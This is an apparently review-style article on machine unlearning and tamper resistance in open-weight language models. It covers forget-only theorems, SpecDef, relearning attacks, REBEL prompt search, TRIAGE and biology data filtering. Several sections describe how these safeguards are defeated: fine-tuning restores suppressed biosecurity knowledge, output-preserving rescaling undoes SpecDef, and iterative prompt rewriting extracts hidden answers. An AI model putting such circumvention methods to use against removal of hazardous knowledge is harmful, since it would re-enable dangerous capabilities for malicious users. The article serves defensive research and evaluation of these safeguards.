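The argument also works only if both training orders have the same reference. They do if the forget set is all of stage A, since removing A leaves only B in either order. If the forget set is only part of A, retraining in the original order gives each model its own reference, and the theorem doesn't rule out each model matching its own reference.

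### The order of stages in Llama and Qwen

Language models aren't linear, so Yu and colleagues tested whether order matters for them too. They took five Llama and Qwen models with between 1 and 14 billion weights and trained each in four stages: following instructions, facts about invented authors, school mathematics, and refusals of unsafe questions. The first three stages always came in that order, while the refusals came first, second, third or last. They then removed the refusals from all 20 models, using gradient ascent, NPO and SimNPO. (Refusals made a convenient forget set. Nobody would want to remove them from a real product.)

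The effect on mathematics depended heavily on the order. With gradient ascent, the change in accuracy varied across the four orders by 24 percentage points for the 13-billion-weight Llama model and by 28 points for the 14-billion-weight Qwen model. Some models that started with nearly identical predictions diverged within a few steps, so a developer can't predict the result of an edit from the model's answers alone.

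In 13 of the 15 combinations of model and method, the refusals were hardest to remove when the model had learned them last. Recently learned material also seems to come back faster. Rosati and colleagues varied when Pythia-160M, a small open model, saw a block of training text, and recovery was generally faster when the block came later. They explain this with a model with a single weight. One harmful example moves the weight from 0 to 0.1 or −0.1, and each later harmless example shrinks it by 10%. After 50 harmless examples, the weight is about 0.0005 or −0.0005. The harmful label can still be read exactly from the weight's sign, but relearning it takes almost as long as learning it the first time.

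How deeply the model forgot also depended on the training order. Yu and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion weights on 40 unsafe questions, each with a refusal and two differently worded harmful answers, then used gradient ascent to unlearn one of the wordings. In four of the six training orders, only the targeted wording became less likely. In the two orders where the model had learned the targeted wording first, the other wording also became less likely than the refusal. The experiment is small, but a developer who tested only the targeted wording would get a similar result in all six orders.

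These experiments show that order matters, but they don't measure how far each edited model was from its reference, because Yu and colleagues didn't compare the edited models with retrained ones. They also ran the larger models only once for each order to limit computing, so chance may account for some of the 24 and 28 points. Real hazardous documents are usually scattered through the first and longest stage of training rather than grouped in a separate stage.

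Yu and colleagues conclude that for a model trained in stages, an editing method can have at most two of three properties: using only the forget set, working without knowledge of the training history, and matching the retrained reference. They exclude methods that use retained data, methods that prepare for deletion during training, and certified methods with more access to the data or the model. The first exclusion covers RMU and many similar methods for removing hazardous knowledge, which also train on harmless text to preserve the model's other abilities.

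### Information the model no longer has

Editing with only the forget set can fail even when training has a single stage. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* (Radić, Singhal and Sanyal, 2026) gives the example of a model whose threshold is the smallest positively labeled number in its training set. A training set with positive labels at 3, 5 and 12 and another with positive labels at 3, 9 and 12 both produce a threshold of 3. Retraining without the 3 gives a threshold of 5 in the first case and 9 in the second. An editor that sees only the model and the deleted record gets the same input in both cases, so it can't determine which threshold is correct.

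Randomizing the editor doesn't help much. Suppose that when there is nothing to delete, the editor leaves the model nearly unchanged 99.9% of the time. After the deletion, the edited model can't be near both 5 and 9, so for at least one of the training sets it misses at least half the time, while the correctly retrained model misses 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 500, so with a negligible δ, ε is at least 6.2. Radić and colleagues prove a general version using Rényi divergence, a related measure of how much two random outcomes differ. For a standard classifier that separates two categories with the widest possible margin, they show that no finite limit holds for every dataset, even when only one record is deleted, unless the editor is allowed to damage models that need no deletion.

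They also calculate how much extra information a model would have to store to support exact deletion. In their construction, an ordinary threshold model trained on 1,000 records, with a million possible threshold positions, carries about 10 bits of information about its data. Supporting the exact deletion of up to 100 records takes about 1,000 bits. In ridge regression, a common way of fitting a linear model, the ordinary weights can carry no information about the data. For example, a category with one positive and one negative label gets a weight of zero, and so does a category with ten of each. With a penalty of 1, deleting one positive label should change the weight to −0.5 in the first category and −0.05 in the second, but the original weight of zero isn't enough to determine which result is correct.

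This is a worst-case result, and it doesn't rule out an accurate edit of a particular model. A model that stored its whole training set could support any deletion. Large language models memorise a good deal of their training text, but Radić and colleagues leave open whether an editor could use those memories, and they haven't calculated the limits for modern networks.

Yu and colleagues suggest that one option is to stop requiring the edited model to match the retrained reference. Yoon and colleagues want to keep that match as the definition of unlearning, even when retraining is too expensive. In their view, a developer without a reference should justify a substitute or claim a different goal, such as not revealing the information. A different goal is reasonable for hazardous knowledge. An edited model that has less knowledge of toxins than the reference fails to match it, but that gives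 a regulator no reason to object. The theorems limit what a developer can prove about an edit that uses only the forget set, but they don't establish whether the edit removes the knowledge.

### Curvature and the speed of fine-tuning

A developer who gives up on matching the reference can still try to make the removed ability slow to restore. Most theories about this start with curvature, which measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights change.

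In a loss with two weights, the curvature might be 1 in one direction and 10,000 in the other. Gradient descent moves each weight by the slope times the learning rate. If the learning rate is above 2/10,000, each step overshoots the bottom in the steep direction by more than the last, and training breaks down. At a safe rate of 1/10,000, the distance to the bottom in the shallow direction shrinks by only 0.01% per step, so reducing it tenfold takes about 23,000 steps. Without the steep direction, a learning rate of 1 would reach the bottom in one step. Nesterov's accelerated method, the best possible for convex losses when an attacker uses only gradients, needs fewer steps, but the number still grows with the square root of the largest curvature.

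The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 10,000. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) points out that a large condition number doesn't guarantee slow training. The usual formula gives only an upper limit on the remaining distance, so the true distance can fall faster than the limit does. In the two-weight example, an attacker whose starting point is wrong only in the steep direction reaches the bottom in one step at the safe rate.

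Nguyen and colleagues prove a lower limit on the remaining loss that depends on the condition number and the size of the gradients. The limit is high only if the gradients stay small, so they train models to have small gradients on harmful data as well as a large condition number. But their formula adds up the gradients over the attacker's whole run, and the developer can measure them only at the start. If the gradients grow later, the limit can drop below zero and guarantee nothing.

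Tran and Woo (2026), in *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*, measure the whole recovery instead of a single final score. They retrain the edited model on the forget set and add up, over time, how far its error exceeds the best achievable. But an excess of 10 for one step counts as much as an excess of 1 for ten steps, so a model that first produces gibberish and recovers almost immediately can score as well as one that recovers slowly.

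Tran and Woo prove that this delay is at most the condition number times the initial excess loss, and they design their edit to increase both. But raising this upper limit doesn't force the delay to rise, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum effort for an attacker.

The proofs by Tran and Woo and by Nguyen and colleagues also require a convex loss, and their main results require positive curvature in every direction. Real networks break both assumptions, which can make the condition number infinite or meaningless. Tran and Woo further assume that retraining always reaches the best possible weights and that the condition number falls steadily along the way, neither of which is guaranteed in a real network.

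### SpecDef

Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, use the curvature of the loss to make a released model hard to fine-tune. Their method, SpecDef, greatly increases some of a weight matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly the matrix stretches its input in different directions. It also adds layers that cancel the effect on the model's outputs. They prove that the largest curvature of the loss is at least the largest singular value of a chosen matrix multiplied by factors from the surrounding layers.

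SpecDef guarantees that the model computes the same function as before, apart from rounding errors, and that its largest curvature is at least a level the developer chooses. It doesn't guarantee a minimum number of training steps. For non-convex losses, the standard theory only estimates the time needed to reach a point where the slope is small, which may not be where the dangerous ability returns. In practice, SpecDef works because computers have limited precision. Many language models learn nothing at learning rates below about one in a million, because the updates are too small to have any effect. If the curvature is high enough, training breaks down at every larger rate, so no usable rate remains.

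Rosati and colleagues tested this on a Llama model with 8 billion weights after another method had suppressed its biological knowledge. Ordinary fine-tuning restored the knowledge, as it did with all the earlier defences they compared. After SpecDef multiplied some of the singular values by 10,000, training broke down at all five learning rates they tried, and scores on WMDP's biosecurity questions stayed below the 25% expected from guessing. Even with much larger multipliers, scores on general tests changed by no more than about one percentage point before any fine-tuning. Preparing ten layers of a model with 20 billion weights took less than 15 seconds.

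Developers have to find a large enough multiplier by experiment, and one that is too small can help the attacker. With Muon, a newer training algorithm, an unprotected model reached only 29% on the biosecurity questions at a low learning rate, while a model with a multiplier of 1,000 averaged 53%.

SpecDef also blocks training on harmless data as well as harmful data. A hospital, for example, couldn't adapt the model to its own records, and this kind of adaptation is one of the main reasons to release a model's weights. Rosati and colleagues suggest that later methods might slow training only on chosen subjects.

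### What it takes to restore normal speed

Rosati and colleagues then prove that an informed attacker can undo SpecDef and every other defence that raises a network's largest curvature without limit while leaving its outputs unchanged. If the inputs are bounded and the parts of the network between the weight matrices don't amplify changes too much, any such defence has to work by changing the weight matrices.

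By the theorem, if the largest singular value is M, the attacker can lower it to the k-th root of M by using a model about k times as large. A value of a million falls to 1,000 in a model twice as large and to 100 in one three times as large. The developer therefore gains little by choosing an enormous multiplier, since the model size the attacker needs grows only with the multiplier's logarithm.

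In an experiment on a language model with 360 million weights, restoring normal training took about 4 times as many weights for a multiplier of 100,000, 6 times for a million and 10 times for 10 million. At 10 million, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the time per training step from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds, so 100 steps take less than 13 minutes. Protecting every layer with SpecDef had already more than doubled the size of the model.

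Rosati and colleagues had enough computing power to test this attack on only one protected layer of the 8-billion-weight Llama model, but it worked there too. The theorem gives an amount of resources that is enough for the attack to succeed, but doesn't prove that no attack could succeed with less. Rosati and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely and say that simple rescaling and rounding destroyed the model when they tried them.

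The paper also applies the result to any defence that tries to maximise the time needed for harmful training, which is a broader claim than the theorem alone supports. It rules out two other approaches, trapping the attacker at a bad local minimum and moving the weights far from useful ones, but for these it relies on evidence from earlier research and proves no theorem.

In later work on information removal, Rosati and colleagues also tried output-preserving rescaling on a very small language model that they had edited until it lost most of its skill at one task. Fine-tuning restored the skill in 280 steps without the rescaling and in 25 with it. This was a single run, but a developer who reports the recovery time for the weights as released may be overestimating the protection.

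SpecDef may still be useful against accidents, such as a customer's ordinary fine-tuning weakening a model's refusals. Rosati and colleagues suggest looking at cryptography and secure hardware to defend against determined attackers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes mathematical safety guarantees as promising for open models, but says nobody has yet demonstrated them at the scale of the most advanced ones.

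### Why ordinary edits are quickly reversed

Most edits don't change curvature deliberately, and fine-tuning often reverses them within a few dozen steps. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, looked for the reason in an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Each layer represents a piece of text as a long list of numbers, and a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation in these lists across many texts. Unlearning mainly changed the model along those directions. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of the change there, but much less of the change in the minor directions.

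Xiao and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the share of the change that an attacker reverses in a given direction:

recovery ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation in that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If cσ² is 0.1 for a dominant direction, 30 steps reverse 95% of the change. A direction with a hundredth of the variation recovers only 3% in the same time and needs 3,000 steps to reach 95%.

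The formula comes from a linearised model of the network, in which small changes to the weights have a fixed, proportional effect on its representations. Real unlearning often changes the representations a lot, which also changes how they respond to further training. The derivation also assumes that the attacker's data vary mainly in the same directions as the forget set. Under the formula, recovery approaches completeness in every direction if the attacker trains for long enough. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that the attacker's updates in the minor directions tend to cancel out, which would prevent full recovery there, but that argument uses the same kind of approximation.

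They tested the idea with Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), an edit aimed at the minor directions. After editing a model to forget a set of cybersecurity questions, they retrained it on 80% of those questions and tested it on the rest. The original model scored 57.6%. RMU lowered this to 28.7%, and retraining brought it back to 54.6%. Adding MCU to RMU hardly helped, since the model still scored 53.9% after retraining.

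MCU worked better when combined with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the weight updates. With another editing method, called MLP Breaking, the score after retraining was 55.8% without either technique, 52.0% with MCU, 37.2% with CIR and 31.6% with both. With both, the general knowledge score fell only slightly, from 65.1% to 64.7%. The large improvement from CIR fits the theory, because CIR also keeps the edit away from the dominant directions. MCU's small effect on its own suggests that aiming the goal of an edit at the minor directions isn't enough if the weight updates still move the model along the dominant ones.

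## Experiments that retrain edited models on the removed subject

Heuristic unlearning offers no proof of what remains in the model, so researchers test it with relearning experiments. They train the edited model further and check whether the removed ability returns.

### How the main methods edit a model

Most methods train the finished model on two kinds of text at once, the forget set and a sample of harmless text. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, write the usual loss as

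α₁ × L_forget + α₂ × L_retain

The forget term falls as the model gets worse at the unwanted subject. The retain term rises if the model changes on harmless text. The two constants set how much each term counts. The methods differ mainly in the forget term.

Gradient difference uses the ordinary prediction error with its sign reversed:

L = −(error on the forget set) + α × (error on harmless text)

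With α = 0, this is gradient ascent. Prediction error has no upper limit, so the loss can keep falling long after the model stops producing sensible text about the subject.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) slows down as it succeeds. For a passage x from the forget set, its loss is

L = −(2/β) × log σ(−β × log(π(x)/π₀(x)))

Xiao and colleagues show that each update equals a gradient ascent update multiplied by 2σ(β log(π(x)/π₀(x))). Here π(x) is the probability that the edited model gives the passage, π₀(x) is its probability under the original model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The multiplier starts at 1. If β is 0.1, it falls below 0.1 once each token of a 100-token passage is about a quarter less likely than under the original model.

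Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers. At one chosen layer, the model represents each token t as a list of numbers h(t). The forget term adds up, over all the tokens in a passage,

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

where u is a random direction that the developer draws once and keeps, and c sets how far to push. Training drags every passage about the unwanted subject toward the same meaningless point, which leaves the later layers with little to work with. The retain term penalises any change in h on harmless text.

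Dang and colleagues tested whether the direction has to be random. Their training target is the original representation plus a fixed vector. On Mistral-7B, an open model, a random vector lowered the WMDP score from 55.7% to 25.5%. A vector associated with truthful answers lowered it to 25.0% and made the model more truthful on other questions. If training hit this target exactly, subtracting the vector would recover the original representation. A model can therefore score no better than guessing while that layer still holds all the information.

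Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is designed to withstand an attacker's later fine-tuning. It uses meta-learning, which means optimising how a model performs after further training. During the edit, the developer simulates fine-tuning attacks and adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the model still does badly on the unwanted subject after an attack. TAR works best against attacks that resemble the simulated ones.

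### Recovering knowledge or teaching it

Suppose a developer edits a model until it no longer gives a toxin's breakdown temperature. A tester then fine-tunes the model on a document that states the temperature, and the model gives the right answer again. This result doesn't show whether the edit removed the knowledge, because a model never trained on the temperature before could also have learned it from the document.

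The number of training steps a model takes to recover the removed subject is only weak evidence of whether the knowledge was still there. A model that recovers in ten steps probably still contained the knowledge, but nobody knows how many steps a model without it would have needed. Some defences also slow down all training, whether or not the knowledge remains.

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests whether an edited model still holds the removed facts by retraining it on some of them and testing it on the others. The facts can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. Deeb and Roger edit the model to forget all of them, then split them at random into two sets, T and V. The attacker fine-tunes the model on T and tests it on V. Since the facts in T don't reveal those in V, a model that now answers questions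 about V well must have held the answers before the fine-tuning. The attack works when an edit hides many facts in the same way, because undoing the hiding for T then undoes it for V too.

Deeb and Roger also define removal precisely, as zero mutual information between the edited weights and the answer. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, a model that had lost this fact should have come out no different, apart from the randomness of training. High accuracy on V shows that the mutual information is high, while accuracy near chance suggests, but doesn't prove, that it is low.

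Deeb and Roger tested gradient difference, RMU and training on false answers, mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. The facts came from a list of twentieth-century events, a general knowledge test, and a version of WMDP with overlapping questions removed. Each attack trained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The edits used plain text and the attacks used multiple-choice questions, so an edit that suppressed only one format would fail. They considered only edits that lowered performance on harmless material by at most 5%.

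After the attack, the edited models reached at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same training. This percentage slightly overstates how much knowledge the attack recovered, because guessing already scores 25%, but the attack still recovered most of it. For example, if the original model scored 65%, an edited model with 88% of that accuracy would score 57%, which is about 80% of the original's lead over guessing.

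Stronger edits did not remove the targeted knowledge. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until the model's accuracy on harmless questions had fallen to 25%, and retraining still brought back much of its knowledge of the dates.

Two controls make the result more convincing. When Deeb and Roger ran the attack on invented birthdays that a model had never seen, it scored at most 31.2%, so training on some facts (T) teaches almost nothing about the held-out ones (V). They also built a model that certainly contained hidden facts, by teaching birthdays to its first half and then editing only its second half. The edit kept some of the birthdays and suppressed others, lowering accuracy on the suppressed ones to 35%. The attack quickly raised that accuracy to 83%.

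Some methods were better at removing facts that a model had learned recently. When Deeb and Roger taught a model the invented birthdays by fine-tuning and then removed them, RMU again left most of the knowledge recoverable, but gradient difference and false answers kept recovery below 35%. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easier to reverse. Many unlearning experiments, including those on TOFU, also use invented facts taught by fine-tuning, so they may make a method look better than it would on knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage of training.

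Deeb and Roger acknowledge that an edit could pass the test without removing anything if it hid each fact in a different part of the network. They also acknowledge that the test needs facts that are independent of one another. It can't be used for a skill such as troubleshooting an experiment, because training the model on half the steps would help it with the other half, whatever it knew before.

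In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model that the WMDP researchers had edited with RMU. They used a handful of examples from outside the removed subject so that the fine-tuning would not teach it. The model's biosecurity score rose from about 30% to 62%, close to the 64% it had scored before the edit. A model edited with NPO and one trained only to refuse also recovered much of their lost accuracy. Łucki and colleagues concluded that unlearning mostly obscures knowledge, as refusal training does.

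### How the learning rate decides the verdict

In the paper that introduced SpecDef, Rosati and colleagues retrained models protected by ten earlier defences, using five learning rates, and counted the training steps each model needed to pass 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions. All the models were versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives averages over three runs for four of the defences and the unedited model. If a model had not passed 60% after 510 steps, the brackets show its final score.

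| Edit | Rate 10⁻⁶ | Rate 5×10⁻⁶ | Rate 10⁻⁵ | Rate 3×10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| RMU | 510 (55.8%) | 40 | 30 | 23 |
| NPO | 510 (50.6%) | 66 | 40 | 46 |
| Gradient difference | 510 (44.4%) | 223 | 70 | 50 |
| TAR | 510 (30.7%) | 126 | 66 | 66 |

At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, RMU delayed the attacker by about ten steps, and TAR by fewer than fifty. At 10⁻⁶, all four edited models stayed below the threshold for the whole test, while the unedited model reached it in 93 steps. A developer who tried only the lower rate could truthfully report that RMU had withstood more than five times as much training as the unedited model. By the end of the test at that rate, RMU had almost reached the threshold and TAR was still close to guessing, but TAR's protection also collapsed at the higher rates.

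A tester can't calculate the result at one learning rate from the result at another. If only the total distance the weights move mattered, a tenfold lower rate would need ten times as many steps, or 200 for the unedited model and 300 for RMU. The unedited model needed fewer than 100, and RMU needed far more than 300.

Averages can also mislead. Gradient difference took an average of 223 retraining steps at a learning rate of 5×10⁻⁶, with a standard deviation of 248. These figures are consistent with two runs of about 80 steps and one that reached the limit of 510. An attacker can restart with a new random seed, so the 80-step runs are a better measure of how well the method resists retraining.

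This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with T and V because the unedited model started at 48.2%, so any model had to learn something new to pass 60%, even if only how to handle the questions. The small gap between the edited and unedited models is still strong evidence that most of the knowledge had survived. A model that had never learned the subject would be a better baseline than the unedited one, because it would show how long it takes to learn the subject from scratch.

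Deeb and Roger had a similar result with RepNoise, a defence that adds noise to a model's representations of harmful text. After searching more learning rates and training lengths than for the other methods, they recovered as much knowledge as by fine-tuning the original model. They expect that a wide enough search would defeat other defences that work by slowing down fine-tuning. SpecDef was the only defence that withstood all five learning rates in Rosati and colleagues' comparison, though an informed attacker can undo it.

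The ranking of the defences can change with the learning rate used in fine-tuning. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-2-7B on harmful instructions and measured how often the models then gave harmful answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, the model protected with their own method, BECON, gave harmful answers 1.0% of the time, compared with 13.0% for RepNoise. At 5×10⁻⁵, RepNoise did far better, with 9.6% against 34.3% for BECON. At 10⁻⁴, BECON was ahead again, with 47.9% against 54.5%, but neither method offered much protection.

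### Defences from 2026 and their attack budgets

Newer defences do slow relearning in their developers' own tests, but those tests differ greatly in how much training they allow the attacker.

Nguyen and colleagues based their training method BECON, a form of model immunisation, on their theory of small gradients and large condition numbers. They combined it with NPO to remove biosecurity knowledge from Zephyr-7B. After three passes through the relearning data, the score of the model trained with NPO alone had risen from 26% to 51%, while the model trained with both methods stayed at 26%. When the attacker used 60 examples, the scores were 63% with NPO alone and 36% with both.

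Three passes and 60 examples are a small budget for an attack. In the experiment with harmful instructions, Nguyen and colleagues ran the attack for longer, and BECON's rate of harmful answers rose from 1.0% after five passes to 27.5% after 20 and 50.2% after 50. After 100 passes, the rates for BECON, TAR and RepNoise were all between 52% and 56%. Nguyen and colleagues say that BECON slows harmful fine-tuning but doesn't prevent it.

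Xiao and colleagues allowed the attacker much more training when they tested Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), their edit that targets the minor directions. The attacker made 100 passes through the training questions, and the test used a separate set of questions, as in Deeb and Roger's experiment.

However, the test sets were very small, with about 41 cybersecurity questions and 29 biology questions, a fifth of the 203 and 144 available. After the attack, the best biology edit scored 26.4% with MCU and 29.7% without it, a difference of about one question. The cybersecurity result, an improvement of 5.6 points, is more convincing. But when sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights where small changes barely affect the loss, replaced MCU, it did better on the cybersecurity questions (28.5% against 31.6%, where lower is better) and worse on biology.

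Xiao and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the edited model to imitate the original model's activations. The best edit held up well, and the model scored 28.7% on cybersecurity after the attack. This result is useful evidence about how the edit works, but an attacker who has the original model doesn't need to repair the edited one.

A third approach sets selected weights to zero. In *Distance Is Not Enough*, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue that an edit lasts if it changes weights that matter for the forget set but not for anything else. During fine-tuning, the gradient for a weight is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies. If that activation is close to zero on the attacker's text, training hardly changes the weight, so an edit to it survives. Their method, Forget-Retain Pruning (FRP), therefore selects weights whose inputs are active mainly on the forget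 set. The argument weakens if the attacker also has text about the removed subject, because that text activates the same inputs.

Chen and colleagues attacked an FRP-edited version of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct by training it for one pass on harmless data at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The model's cybersecurity score was 58.3% before the edit, 42.9% after it and 41.7% after the attack. When the model was edited with RMU instead, the attack raised the score from 47.9% to 55.2%. FRP resisted the attack but left the score far above the 25% expected from guessing. It also lowered the general knowledge score from 78.8% to 66.8%, a loss few developers would accept for a partial removal.

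The experiments on TOFU's invented authors used stronger attacks and smaller models, and included a retrained reference model. They measured how readily a model completes the removed answers, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the attacker trained on the removed and retained answers together, this score rose from 0.105 to 0.742 for RMU on Llama-3.2-1B, from 0.055 to 0.104 for FRP, and from 0.064 to 0.071 for the reference. FRP came close to the reference, but its general usefulness score before the attack was 0.384, compared with 0.596. The models had also learned these facts through fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger found that such facts are easier to remove.

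### Damage that looks like removal

Chen and colleagues included a deliberately useless edit as a control. They added random noise to many of Qwen's weights, changing them almost as much in total as FRP had. The noisy model still scored 56.2% on cybersecurity, so the noise had removed almost no knowledge. After the relearning attack, its score dropped by 2.7 points, compared with 1.2 for FRP. Judged only by how much the score rises after an attack, the noise would count as the more robust method, because the attack had almost nothing to restore.

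An edit can also lower the score on a dangerous subject by damaging related knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, Ataee and Triantafillou (2026) measure how widely an edit affects a model. For each weight, they average the squared gradient of the prediction error over a collection of text, which shows how sensitive the model's predictions are to that weight. They compare these sensitivities before and after the edit on three collections: the forget set, harmless text from the same field, and general text from Wikipedia.

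TRIAGE sorts edits into four classes by how much they change the sensitivities on the forget set, neighbouring text and general text. An edit is a no-op if the sensitivities change by less than 1.5% on all three. It is globally destructive if the change on general text is at least 75% of the larger of the other two changes. Otherwise, it is partially localised if the change is larger on the forget set than on neighbouring text, and collateral dominant if it is not.

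Ataee and Triantafillou applied this to 12 methods and found that edits with similar forgetting scores could change a model very differently. In Llama-3.1-8B, three of the methods for removing WMDP knowledge were no-ops. RMU changed the sensitivities by 7.05% on the forget set, 6.04% on neighbouring text and 0.24% on general text, so it counts as partially localised. An adaptive version of RMU changed them by 6.43% on the forget set and 6.62% on neighbouring text, so it counts as collateral dominant. The figures for neighbouring text are uncertain by more than a percentage point, so the difference between these two classes may be due to chance.

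RMU increased the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by a factor of about 10,000 on the forget set and about 100 on harmless text from the same field. Perplexity on general text was unaffected, so a developer who tested only on Wikipedia would have missed the harm to the model's performance on ordinary biology and computer security text.

TRIAGE can't detect hidden knowledge, and Ataee and Triantafillou say that a large change doesn't prove removal. For example, RMU changed the model more on the dangerous subject than anywhere else, as measured by TRIAGE, but retraining restores most of the knowledge.

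### Hidden knowledge that prompts can reach

Some edits fail without any retraining. In *REBEL*, Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) used a second language model to rewrite questions repeatedly, keeping the versions that brought an edited model closest to the removed answer. On a sample of 100 biosecurity questions, this search succeeded on about a third with the most resistant edits and on more than 90% with the least resistant, compared with 21% to 32% when the questions were asked directly.

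These figures probably overstate how much knowledge remained. The model that wrote the prompts had the right answer and could try up to 4,220 prompts per question. With only four options, enough attempts might lead even a model without the knowledge to pick the right letter. Running the same search on a model that never learned the subject would show how often this happens.

The search worked best on a model trained to answer "I don't know" and worst on one edited with gradient difference. These large differences suggest that the search doesn't succeed automatically. But the poor result on the gradient difference model doesn't prove that the knowledge was removed, because the search would also do poorly on a damaged model that answers every question with the same letter.

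### What success and failure establish

If an attack recovers answers that it could not have supplied, the knowledge was not removed. Deeb and Roger's experiment meets this condition because the facts it tests are independent of the facts used for retraining, and their control with unseen birthdays confirms this.

A failed attack gives much less information than a successful one, even when the tester has access to the weights. Łucki and colleagues tried to read answers directly from the RMU model's internal activations, layer by layer, and did little better than chance. Light fine-tuning of the same model restored nearly all of its score, so the failure showed only that this way of reading the activations didn't work, not that the knowledge had been removed.

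A developer who reports a failed attack therefore has to specify which data the attacker had, how many training steps they ran, which learning rates and training algorithms they tried, and how many times they repeated the attack. Deeb and Roger also ask developers to say whether a method is meant to remove information or only to make it harder to reach. They accept that the weaker aim could be enough for safety if the information became hard enough to reach. But a developer who claims this has to estimate the least effort a successful attack would take, and failed attacks don't rule out an easier one that works.

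## Experiments with models that never learned the subject

Data filtering removes hazardous text before training, so the developer doesn't have to remove the knowledge afterwards. The model never trains on the documents the filter catches, so for those documents it is already the retrained reference, and no attack can bring back what it would have learned from them. Any hazardous knowledge an attacker extracts must come from documents the filter missed, facts the model inferred, or material the attacker supplied.

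### Filtering biology out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. They trained some on ordinary web pages and scientific papers, and others on the same material without text related to biological weapons.

To build the filter, the researchers first had a language model pick technical terms out of 15,231 papers on the subjects WMDP covers. The final list has 6,178 terms, including "viral assembly" and "coronaviruses" but also "bioinformatics". The strong version of the filter deletes any document that contains at least two of these terms. The weaker version deletes such a document only if a classifier also flags it. The classifier is a small language model trained to tell WMDP's subjects from ordinary biology.

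The strong filter deleted 8.42% of the web documents in the main stage of training, or about 35 million, and 9.36% of the documents in a shorter final stage with more scientific text. Using the classifier in the final stage lowered that stage's share to 4.96%. Even the two-stage version of the filter added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

On a test set of papers, rewritten papers and web pages, the list of terms flagged 98.2% of the hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44.0% of the documents it flagged were hazardous (its precision).

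Both figures probably overstate how well the filter works. About 36% of the test documents were hazardous, and the share on the web is surely far lower, so harmless documents must make up much more than half of the 35 million deletions. The problem with the recall figure is worse, because the list had already flagged every web page in the test and so couldn't miss any of them. All the measured misses were among the papers and their rewritten versions. Nobody knows how many hazardous web pages contain fewer than two of the terms.

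Filtering lowered the score on WMDP's biosecurity questions from 52.8% to 39.9%. That is still well above the 25% expected from guessing, but it's easy to score well on the benchmark without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%. O'Brien and colleagues found 405 questions that three other models all answered correctly from the answer choices alone. On the remaining 868, filtering lowered the score from 43.2% to 34.7%. In a harder version, where the models rated each answer without seeing the alternatives, the score fell from 36.3% to 24.4%, which is no better than chance. The average over four general tests fell only from 56.1% to 55.5%.

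The researchers checked whether the filtered models did worse only because the filter had also deleted exam-like text. They trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on almost 99,000 harmless multiple-choice documents. Both gained about two points, so unfamiliarity with the format doesn't explain the gap.

### Resistance to fine-tuning and to prompts

O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about the removed subjects. They made two passes through the papers, totaling 305 million tokens and nearly 10,000 training steps. The filtered models resisted the attack for the whole run, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best edits the researchers tried. Those edits used circuit breaking, which, like RMU, scrambles a model's internal activations on hazardous text. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking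 but had no effect on the filtered models.

The attack was long by the standards of this field but used far less computing than the original training. It took about 34 processor-hours (17 hours on two processors), while training one of the models took about 15,600 processor-hours. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not very many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run more. They expect attackers to have more trouble getting good training data, because collecting material more dangerous than WMDP's would require expert help.

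The filtered models could use hazardous information they had never learned when the prompt contained it, as expected from the argument about prompts. The researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet the abstracts of biology papers and had it write 1,000 questions that were easy to answer with the abstract but hard for a non-expert without it. The filtered models answered these questions well when the abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning followed by a prompt that contained the abstract.

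Besides filtering the training data, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology. They had Claude rewrite the papers with errors, some subtle and some blatant, and mixed the results into the final stage of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better on the tests.

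### Why a shorter attack did better

Rosati and colleagues included the strongly filtered model in their comparison of defences. At a learning rate of 3×10⁻⁵, it scored above 60% on WMDP's biosecurity questions after about 126 steps. This attack had little in common with the one the model resisted for 10,000 steps, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Rosati and colleagues |
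|---|---|---|
| Training text | Research papers | Benchmark questions with answers |
| Examples per step | 16 passages of up to 2,048 tokens | 6 questions |
| Learning rate | 2×10⁻⁵ | 3×10⁻⁵ |
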